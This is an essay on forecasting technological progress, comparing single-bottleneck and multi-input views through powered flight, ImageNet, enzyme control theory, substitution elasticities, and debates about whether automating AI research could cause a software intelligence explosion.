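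Sutskever's point about data efficiency could meet both conditions. Kokotajlo sketched how the argument might go. A call-centre program can learn from millions of calls, but a program that runs a company has few examples to learn from, and each mistake is expensive. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from less data, and making networks larger helps, but perhaps not enough. He thought this was a good argument but did not accept it, partly because he had not checked its claims. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight would have to wait until the control problem was solved.

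### Powered flight

In Kokotajlo's essay, two imaginary forecasters in the late 1800s argue about flying machines. One says the key quantity is an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and that people will fly within a few years of engines matching the muscles of birds. The other replies that nobody understands how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, so knowing when engines will match muscles is little help in predicting when people will fly.

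Kokotajlo agreed with the first forecaster before he had any data. Halfway through his draft, he looked up the engine of the Wright Flyer, the aeroplane the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and found that its power-to-weight ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect power-to-weight ratios for engines over a long period, mostly before 1910. The ratio rose over time, and people first flew at about the point where engines matched birds. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade of its invention.

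The data were rough. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Many of the steam figures were based on the weight of a whole locomotive, which is perhaps twice the weight of its engine. The figure for birds came from one species. Kokotajlo thought the graph would look much the same even if the data were off by a factor of two in either direction.

Critics pointed out that he had not predicted anything. He may not have known the engine figures when he had the idea, but he knew when aeroplanes were invented, and a forecaster in 1890 would have had to pick power-to-weight from many measurements. One critic also said the match was off by an order of magnitude. The size of the error depends on which engine and which muscle figure one compares. The Flyer's engine delivered about 110 watts per kilogram, and published figures for the flight muscles of birds run from about 100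 in steady flight to about 400 at take-off. The best engine of 1903 delivered six times as much as the Wrights'.

That engine belonged to Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. His assistant Charles Manly had rebuilt it from a design by Stephen Balzer, and according to Google Arts & Culture, no engine had a better power-to-weight ratio until 1906. It produced 52 horsepower, compared with about 12 for the Wrights' engine. Langley's aeroplane, the Aerodrome, and the Wright Flyer each weighed about 750 pounds with a pilot. Langley launched the Aerodrome twice from a houseboat, in October and December 1903, and it fell into the Potomac both times. The Wrights flew nine days after the second attempt.

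Clément Ader in France and Hiram Maxim in England had also put engine power first. Their steam-powered machines, too, had more power for their weight than the Wright Flyer.

| Aircraft | Horsepower | Weight with crew (lb) | Horsepower per 100 lb | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ader's Éole, 1890 | about 20 | about 650 | 3.1 | Hopped about 50 metres without proper control |
| Maxim's machine, 1894 | about 360 | about 8,000 | 4.5 | Lifted off its track, broke a guard rail and crashed |
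| Langley's Aerodrome, 1903 | 52 | about 750 | 7.0 | Fell into the river twice |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 12 | about 750 | 1.6 | Flew for 59 seconds |

More power would not have helped Langley, so it was not his binding constraint in 1903. He had reason to be confident, because in May 1896 his unpiloted steam-powered model, Aerodrome No. 5, flew 3,300 feet, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. He then mostly scaled the model up. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces text from the National Air and Space Museum, blames the failure on this decision, since the structure, aerodynamics and controls of the small machine did not suit a large one. Langley himself blamed the launching gear. (Moravec had offered Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example of how hard flight is without enough power, which is nearly the reverse of what happened.)

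A standard formula shows what extra power can and can't do. To fly level, an aeroplane needs engine power

$$P = \frac{W v}{\eta \, (L/D)}$$

where $W$ is its weight, $v$ its speed, $\eta$ the share of engine power that the propellers turn into useful thrust, and $L/D$ the ratio of lift to drag. Take an aircraft of 340 kilograms flying at 13 metres a second, with $\eta = 0.75$ and $L/D = 7$, which is roughly the Flyer's situation. It needs about 11 horsepower. If its propellers and its lift-to-drag ratio were both a third worse, it would need about 25, and Langley's engine could easily have supplied that.

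This supports Kokotajlo's claim that power can make up for crude design, but only for some kinds of crudeness. The formula doesn't cover whether the wings will hold together or whether the pilot can keep them level. A more powerful engine fixes neither problem and may put more strain on the wings.

The Aerodrome's 1914 trials support the same conclusion. Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over their patent, tested the machine again to show that an earlier aircraft could have flown. The Aviation Historian's *Politically Incorrect* reports that the old engine now produced only two-thirds of its original power, and that Curtiss replaced Langley's steering with his own controls and reshaped the propellers. He also replaced the flimsy hollow wing ribs, according to *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy*. With about 35 horsepower, the machine managed hops of less than five seconds. Curtiss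 changed too many things to tell which mattered most, but the machine did better with less power than in 1903.

Kokotajlo agreed that control was a problem, but replied that inventors solved it quickly once engines were good enough, and not before. The dates fit, but the Wrights did not need an engine to solve it. They worked out their controls on gliders between 1900 and 1902, and made about a thousand glides in 1902. Their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, then built an engine in about six weeks. The Wrights had calculated that about eight horsepower would be enough.

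Better engines may still have brought the solution forward. People probably had little reason to spend years learning to balance a glider while a powered aeroplane looked hopeless, and more reason once cars and motorcycles showed how light engines were becoming. In that case, the resource attracted effort to the problem without making it easier. The history doesn't show how long the Wrights would have waited if engines had improved more slowly.

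Flight does count against the idea that a technology arrives as soon as its main resource is sufficient. Ader had enough power for his machine's weight in 1890, but nobody made a sustained, controlled flight with a pilot until 13 years later. That delay hardly matters for predicting in 1850 whether people would fly within a century, but a delay that long matters a great deal for deciding what governments should do about AI in the next five years.

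One case can't show how long such delays usually last, and Kokotajlo called it weak evidence. Some readers suggested nuclear fusion as a counterexample, because physicists have made plasmas hotter than the centre of the Sun for decades without building a power station. Others thought fusion still needed stronger magnets, which would make it more like flight. Their disagreement shows how hard it is to identify the key resource before a technology works.

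### ImageNet in 2012

AI has a similar case. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to, and its answer counted as an error if all five were wrong. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the Toronto team's was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%.

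Most of what the Toronto team used was old. Backpropagation, which trains a network by tracing its errors back through its layers and adjusting each connection, had been well known since 1986. By 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues had used it to train convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. Fei-Fei Li's group published ImageNet much later, in 2009, and its contest, with about 1.2 million training images, began in 2010. Nvidia released software in 2007 that made its graphics chips reasonably easy to use for general computing, and in late 2010 it began selling the model of card the team used.

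Backpropagation had therefore been available for 26 years, the contest's data for two, and the cards for less than two. Training took about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which two cards performed in five or six days. The fastest supercomputer of 1986 would have needed about eight years at its full theoretical speed, and one of Moravec's 1-MIPS machines about 16,000 years. McCarthy's suggestion of running a program slowly was impractical for learning from a million images, though it was sensible for processing one.

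The dates rule out backpropagation as the last thing to arrive, and they point to compute and labelled data together rather than compute alone. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, so if it had been trained on only the few thousand photographs in some earlier collections, it would largely have memorised them. Graphics chips did produce good results on smaller problems without ImageNet. In 2011 a Swiss group led by Dan Cireşan used them to train networks that beat people at recognising traffic signs. In 2010 and 2011, researchers who used ImageNet without training a large network on graphics chips got modest scores.

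Labelled data is a resource too, but a forecaster could not have predicted ImageNet from the price of chips. ImageNet depended on millions of photographs that people had put online, tens of thousands of online workers paid to label them, and Li's decision to build a huge collection when most of her colleagues were working on algorithms.

The Toronto team also contributed methods of their own. They randomly switched off parts of the network during training, which made it rely less on memorised details, and used a simpler rule for when its artificial neurons respond, which made training six times as fast in one test. These ideas mattered, but researchers found them within a few years of getting suitable hardware. In this respect ImageNet fits the resource view better than flight does.

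Later events fit this view less well. *On AI and Compute*, a commentary on an analysis by OpenAI, reports that the compute in the largest AI projects doubled every 3.5 months after 2012, or about elevenfold a year. Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip performance, gives a doubling only every 18 months to two years, so the difference came mainly from people spending more money and using more chips at once. They did so largely because AlexNet had shown that large networks were worth paying for. A forecast of AI compute based on chip prices alone would have been far too low, because the amount people were willing to buy depended on whether the ideas worked.

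## The view that several inputs limit progress at once

People who hold the several-inputs view think most AI progress resembles the 2012 ImageNet result, which depended on hardware, data and methods together. A laboratory short of data can buy more, look for algorithms that learn from less, or use compute to generate examples. A laboratory short of good algorithms can train a larger model with the ones it has. Because each input can partly make up for the others, it is often more useful to ask how much faster progress would be with 10% more of each input than to look for a single bottleneck.

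Even if several inputs limit progress at once, some may limit it much more than others. If extra compute would bring nearly all of the gain, this view leads to much the same forecast as the resource view.

### Why hardware and software might keep pace

Barnett inferred that hardware drives progress in algorithms. His critic listed several outside causes that might set the pace of both: how quickly researchers share their results, how fast people learn, how fast the economy grows or how readily organisations adopt new technology. If so, hardware and algorithms both improve about as fast as people can manage, and suddenly doubling the world's chips might do little for algorithms.

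Barnett replied that such a cause should have made other technologies improve just as fast, and few have. This argument works against a cause as broad as economic growth, but less well against one specific to computing. For example, when computers sell well, money and talented people go into both chips and software. Managers who shift spending towards whichever is lagging would also keep the two improving at roughly the same pace.

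These explanations lead to different forecasts if the supply of chips stops growing. Software progress should slow soon afterwards if hardware drives algorithms, but continue if the pace of human work limits both. In that case, AI systems that took over research would quickly remove the human limit on software, though chip factories would still take years to build.

### Shares of control

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The formula now called Amdahl's law applies to any job with several stages. If a stage takes a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

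$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose an AI research project takes 50 days: 40 to write code and 10 to wait while computers run it. Doubling the speed of coding cuts the project to 30 days, which is 1.7 times as fast. Coding ten times as fast cuts it to 14 days, or 3.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave the 10 days of waiting, so faster coding alone can make the project at most five times as fast.

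At the start, both stages limited the project. Speeding up coding by 1% would have saved about 0.8% of the total time, and speeding up the computers by 1% would have saved about 0.2%. Once coding is ten times as fast, it takes only 4 of the 14 days, so the waiting matters more. The main bottleneck in AI research can therefore change from one year to the next.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work. A researcher who could write code instantly would probably plan different experiments and write programs that used to be too much trouble, so the law may understate the benefit.

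Biochemists have a more general way of dividing up the credit. Cells make many substances through chains of reactions, each of which depends on its own enzyme, and textbooks often named one enzyme in a chain as the rate-limiting one. In *The Control of Flux* (1973), Henrik Kacser and James Burns of the University of Edinburgh asked instead how much the flow through the whole chain changes when the amount of one enzyme rises by 1%. If $J$ is the flow and $E_i$ the amount of enzyme $i$, its share of control is

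$$C_i = \frac{E_i}{J}\frac{\partial J}{\partial E_i}, \qquad \sum_i C_i = 1.$$

If an enzyme has a share of 0.3, 1% more of it raises the flow by 0.3%. The shares add up to one because 1% more of every enzyme makes the whole chain run 1% faster. Several enzymes can split that total, though a single rate-limiting enzyme would have a share of one and leave the others with zero. An enzyme's share usually falls as the cell makes more of it, so doubling an enzyme with a share of 0.3 would usually raise the flow by less than 30%.

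Textbooks often named phosphofructokinase as the enzyme that limits how fast cells break down sugar. In 1989, three German biologists reported that yeast with several times the normal amount of this enzyme made alcohol no faster. Extra amounts of any of seven other enzymes in the chain made no difference to the speed either. Either many steps each limited the rate a little, or the limit lay somewhere outside those eight enzymes.

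The shares add up to one only if doubling every input doubles the output. That assumption is reasonable for yeast, but perhaps not for research. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second research team could repeat the first team's work, and that a second copy of an idea is mostly worthless. If doubling every input brings only 50% more progress, the shares add up to less than one, and every input can look weak at the same time.

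Researchers can't experiment on an AI company as they can on a yeast cell, but economists can look at its spending instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that a company which minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's share of control. If another dollar spent on chips brought more progress than another dollar spent on salaries, the company would move money from salaries to chips until an extra dollar brought the same progress from either. A research budget therefore shows roughly what the company believes about its own limits, but not what would happen if one input became a hundred times as plentiful.

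### How far labour can replace compute

Large changes like that depend on the elasticity of substitution, which economists usually study with the constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y = \left[a K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $K$ is compute, $L$ is research labour, $a$ is the weight on compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. (When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^a L^{1-a}$.)

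With one unit of each input and equal weights, output is 1 whatever the elasticity. If labour rises to 100 and compute stays at 1, an elasticity of 0.5 makes both exponents in the formula $-1$, so output is $1/(0.5 + 0.5/100)$, or about 1.98.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 units of labour | Compute's share of control | Output if compute then doubles | Output if labour doubles instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
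| 0 | 1 | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 3.92 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 9% | 32.6 | 57.3 |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, unlimited labour never lifts output above 2, because the labour term shrinks to zero and leaves $1/0.5$. At 1, output has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase in labour raises it only tenfold. At 2, output depends mostly on labour and hardly on compute.

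So the three views can describe the same laboratory at different elasticities. When the elasticity is near zero and researchers are plentiful, compute is close to being the only binding constraint. When the elasticity is high, no single input holds up progress for long.

The formula may describe modest changes well, but it gives absurd results at the extremes. With an elasticity of 2 and 100 units of labour, it gives an output of 25 with no compute, although nobody could develop a modern AI model without a computer.

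### AI systems that do AI research

The elasticity matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published with the research organisation Forethought, that progress might then keep accelerating even if nobody added hardware. Better software would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which would improve the software further.

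New ideas tend to get harder to find, which pulls the other way. Most work on the question uses a model from the economist Charles Jones. Leaving out a constant, it is

$$\dot{A} = A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves and $R$ is research effort. A larger $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a $\lambda$ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another. If AI does all the research, and its research effort rises in proportion to $A$, then software grows at a rate proportional to $A^{\lambda - \beta}$. Growth speeds up if $\lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

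With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the returns are 1.25, and software improves four times as fast as at the start once it is about a thousand times as efficient. With $\beta = 1.25$, the returns are 0.8, and software at that same level of efficiency improves at less than a fifth of its original rate. A modest error in measuring the returns can therefore change a forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

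Eth and Davidson estimate the returns by comparing past software progress with past growth in research effort. They conclude that the efficiency of language models has recently doubled about every six months, probably faster than research effort has grown, which suggests returns above 1. However, they measure research effort by the number of human researchers. Those researchers also had more compute every year, which accounts for some of the progress.

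They do consider two ways in which hardware could stop the acceleration. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. They expect both to slow progress, but think better algorithms could also reduce the compute and time that experiments and training runs need.

Epoch AI was more sceptical. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between experiments and insight in AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, this would cap AI software progress at five or six times its present speed, however many AI researchers were added. Epoch AI expected the acceleration to end before software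 became even ten times as efficient.

The cap is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 4 at 0.67, 32 at 0.83 and about 1,000 at 0.91, so an estimate of the elasticity that is off by a tenth can change the forecast greatly.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks factories are a poor guide to automated research. Studies of factories usually cover variation in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the number of workers but not their ability. Eight AI researchers in one survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Companies also eventually reorganise their work around an input that becomes plentiful, and fast AI systems might do this in days or weeks.

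Davidson also doubts that the cap could be as low as ten, because an enormous workforce could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and tune every part of the software. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

One reader of Davidson's note imagined a world with as much compute as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks slowly. Applied to that world with equal weights, the formula implies that billions of brilliant researchers could make progress only a few times faster than Bob. That seems absurd, since a few thousand ordinary researchers would surely do far better. The reader argued that the formula's cap is relative to the starting mix of compute and labour, and that today's mix may already be short of one or the other. Davidson found this a convincing objection to the simple version of the formula.

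The argument also depends on whether the limiting input is compute or the number of experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer of these experiments are possible than ten years ago, yet software has not improved more slowly. This is some of the best evidence for his view, but the number of researchers grew over the same years, and methods that work on small models may have been easier to find earlier.

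He ended up thinking that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

### What the companies' own choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity inside AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the two replace each other easily, companies should have responded by giving each employee far more compute. The equation, leaving out the constant, is

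$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)$$

where $K$ is compute for research, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is their pay and $r$ is the price of compute.

The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that elasticity, a company would give each employee six times as much compute if pay doubled relative to the price of compute, and a shortage of chips would not stop automated research from accelerating.

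Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of frontier-size experiments it could support. Chips had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so quickly that each such experiment cost more. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, so they read the result as roughly zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

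In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. The two estimates therefore imply opposite forecasts, and the paper leaves open which version of the model is right.

The data can't settle whether several inputs limit progress at once. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption is especially damaging to the estimate with frontier-size experiments, because it fixes the number of such experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development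 compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about how companies divide their compute.

The other estimate is also fragile. A better algorithm lets a researcher do the same experiment on fewer chips, so the effective price of compute has fallen faster than rental prices have. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute for this, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They call this result qualitatively similar to their main ones. But 0.89 is below 1, the dividing line in their model, although the estimate is too imprecise to show which side of 1 the true value is on.

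Even an elasticity of 1 might not be enough for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, that about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending went to compute and one third to researchers. From late 2022, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighted by their shares of spending, these rates mean research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew roughly threefold a year, which implies returns to research of about 0.96.

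Those returns apply when compute and labour grow together. If automation raises only labour, and the elasticity is 1, the returns fall to a third, about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, based on counts of published papers, had central values above 1, but the same correction brings them below 1 too. So even without a hard ceiling, fixed hardware could stop the acceleration.

The two-thirds share also lowers the limits calculated in the earlier debate, which assumed equal weights. At an elasticity of 0.83, the limit falls from 32 times today's speed to about 7.6. If OpenAI's spending reflects what compute is worth to it, Davidson's preferred range is less reassuring for people who expect an explosion.

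Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in their own figures. Papers about language models leave out ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which link a network's layers and came largely from computer vision. Figures for one company leave out what it learns from universities. The Jones model also lets an unlimited number of researchers produce unlimited progress immediately, although experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others.

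Finding better algorithms may depend on compute in a way that is harder to work around. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports research suggesting that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could find many small improvements but miss the important ones. Cunningham and colleagues interpret similar evidence differently. They suggest that companies may have looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more compute every year, and that with a fixed supply they might learn to make better use of small training runs.

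### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their answer is a product of three quantities, which must be greater than 1:

$$\text{returns to research} \times \text{effect of AI on research} \times \text{effect of software on AI} > 1$$

They set the returns to research at about 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Regressing that score on compute gives a value of about 6.5 for the effect of software on AI, so tripling software efficiency adds about seven points.

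How much each point helps research is unknown, but the condition requires at least 15%. Seven points at that rate would nearly triple research effort, about what it takes to triple software efficiency again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the actual figure has been about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic more recently estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold.

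However, a recent change might not show in a 16-point average. If productivity had risen by only 10% over the first eight points, it would have risen by more than 17% with each of the remaining eight, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to bring a larger benefit as models improve.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold yearly software progress for everything that goes into a model, including later stages of training. Using that figure instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper's assumed rate, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026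 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is useful for showing which numbers matter, but I would not rely on its conclusion.

*Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, argues that shortages of data, compute or experiments could each cause an acceleration in AI progress to fade. It doesn't treat the evidence for any of these limits as overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

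Automated research could also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level code that tells chips how to do a calculation. If a kernel already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, even perfect code can only double the kernel's speed. AI systems could quickly exhaust such improvements and then depend on harder ones that they are worse at finding.

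For the same reason, it matters whether AI becomes more efficient or more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks that make up research as complements, so a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but extra copies don't help with tasks the system can't do. Greater capability reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. The paper's model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, so it can show how human labour stops being the constraint but not whether chips would then become the constraint.

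Hardware would change too, because more capable AI would earn money that companies could spend on chips, and it might also improve the chips themselves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate both effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. So even if software alone cannot cause an explosion, a wider one may still happen later.

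Experiments that vary compute and labour separately would give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted AI companies to randomise both inputs.

In an appendix, METR describes a related test in which it asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. People who had worked on NanoGPT estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This suggests that agents could not yet turn more spending into steady progress. But the agents' curve came from a single run, and their costs combined AI labour with compute for experiments, so the test can't show which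 of the two limited their progress.

An easier method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers might reveal each input's share of control, but little about the elasticity. Starting from an even balance, doubling labour raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1 and by 46% at 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases. The differences become obvious only after a much larger change. A hundredfold increase in labour, for example, multiplies output by about 2, 10 and 30 respectively. No company could hire a hundred times as many researchers for an experiment, but it might be able to run a hundred times as many AI agents.

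## Why performance follows S-curves

The last-step view attributes the performance S-curve to investment that arrives once somebody solves the last problem. Heninger attributed it mainly to the design itself, because the first and last few rounds of work on a new design improve it less than the rounds in between. He expected S-curves even if investment grew steadily regardless of the returns, though he agreed that promising designs attract money and that this probably makes the curve steeper.

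Plotting performance against total spending instead of time is one way to test this. Suppose every million dollars improves a machine by one point, and its makers spend 1, 2, 10, 30, 30, 10, 2 and 1 million dollars in successive years. The machine's score goes 1, 3, 13, 43, 73, 83, 85, 86, which is an S-curve over time. Plotted against total spending, the same scores form a straight line. If Heninger is right, real technologies should still show an S-curve when plotted against spending.

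Few histories record spending well enough for this test, so most of the evidence is indirect. The case for investment as an explanation is also weaker because the commenter admitted confusing performance with market size, and investment more obviously affects how many units a company sells than how good a design can get.

### Particle accelerators

Heninger's example was the particle accelerator. A Van de Graaff generator pushes particles across a single very high voltage, and it sparks if the voltage gets too high. A cyclotron, which Ernest Lawrence invented around 1930, uses a magnet to bend the particles into a spiral so that they cross a modest voltage many times. Heninger thought this change might raise the energy by a few orders of magnitude once engineers had worked through several versions. The record collision energies in his post for AI Impacts form three S-curves, from about 1930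 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010.

The older designs reached a physical limit. As particles approach the speed of light they become harder to accelerate, so in a cyclotron they fall out of step with the alternating voltage. Lawrence planned to overcome this with an enormous magnet and a very high voltage, but his laboratory finished the machine in 1946 to a new design, which changed the frequency of the voltage as the particles sped up.

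Later accelerators fired their beams at stationary targets, which wastes most of the energy. When a proton with an energy of 28 billion electronvolts hits a stationary proton, only about 7 billion are available to make new particles, and doubling the beam's energy raises that by about 40%. When two such beams collide head-on, all 56 billion are available. Physicists began colliding beams of protons in 1971, near the start of the third curve.

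These limits came from the designs, and money alone was a poor way to overcome them, which supports Heninger's explanation of why the curves flatten. The case provides less evidence about the slow start and the steep middle, because investment was far from steady. Energies rose quickly while physicists were building much bigger and more expensive machines. Lawrence's first cyclotron fitted in the palm of a hand, while the one his laboratory finished in 1946 had a magnet more than four and a half metres across.

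### Trial and error with connected parts

A mathematical model can hold effort constant in a way that history doesn't. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. The components affect one another, as when a new car engine needs different mountings and a different cooling system. Every attempt to improve the technology has four steps:

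1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of components that it affects, including itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for everything in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

If there is a single component and each attempt draws its cost evenly between zero and some maximum, the chance that an attempt lowers the cost equals the current cost as a share of the maximum. When the cost is a hundredth of the maximum, only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Each success still halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer. It takes 99 attempts to bring the average cost down to 1% of its starting value and 999 to reach 0.1%.

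Larger clusters improve more slowly because several random draws have to turn out well together. If every component already costs a tenth of its maximum, an attempt on a lone component succeeds one time in ten, but an attempt on a cluster of three succeeds about one time in 220. When every cluster has the same size $d$, the cost after many attempts $t$ follows a power law:

$$c(t) \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

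Here $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With $\gamma = 1$ and clusters of one, ten times as many attempts cut the cost to a tenth. With clusters of three, they cut it only to 46% of its original level. Doubling the number of attempts then cuts the cost by about 20%, and studies of manufacturing often report a similar fall each time total production doubles. The number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate.

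The model's power law lacks the slow start of an S-curve. If engineers make the same number of attempts every year, the cost falls fastest at the start and then ever more slowly, without reaching a floor. This fits Heninger's view that progress slows under steady effort. For progress to start slowly, the number of attempts has to start small and grow, as it might when early sales pay for more research. That is close to the commenter's explanation, so a full S-curve may need both investment to speed progress up and an ageing design to slow it down.

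The model also produces stalls and jumps when clusters differ in size. A component can improve when an attempt starts with it or with another component that affects it, so in the long run its progress depends on the smallest cluster it belongs to. The slowest component to improve is the one whose smallest cluster is largest, and it limits how fast the whole technology improves. A highly connected component doesn't have to be a bottleneck if changing a simpler component also improves it.

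In one simulation with seven components, the component slowest to improve belonged only to clusters of at least four, while the next slowest belonged to a cluster of two. The other components' costs fell until the slowest made up nearly all of the total cost. The total then stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply on the rare occasions when an attempt to improve that component succeeded. In another simulation, four components tied for slowest. Their chance improvements came at different times and averaged out, so the total fell fairly smoothly.

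The simulation with a single slowest component resembles the last-step view, since everything else improves while one obstacle remains. But the model adds up the costs of the components, so every improvement lowers the total as soon as somebody makes it. No component is ever finished, and after a big success, a different component may limit progress for a while.

McNerney and colleagues proposed a test that compares products' cost histories with engineers' charts of how the products' parts interact, but they did not run it. They also admit that a knowledgeable designer should do better than random search. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this model and several related ones for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. It also describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which logic circuits evolve towards set goals, and complicated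 circuits appear only after circuits of intermediate complexity. If other technologies develop the same way, people can reach a complete solution only if partial solutions are useful for something.

### Optical fibre

Optical fibre is the documented case that best fits the last-step view. Engineers rate a fibre system by multiplying its data rate by the distance a signal can travel before a repeater has to renew it. The first systems, in the late 1970s, carried 45 million bits a second and needed a repeater about every ten kilometres. In laboratory results, data rate times distance roughly doubled every year from 1975 to 2000.

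That long trend consists of several S-curves, one for each generation of the technology. According to Heninger, most new generations needed a single major change, such as a different wavelength of light. The fourth generation needed three changes that worked only together. It arrived later than the trend implied, and performance then rose faster than usual until it returned to the trend.

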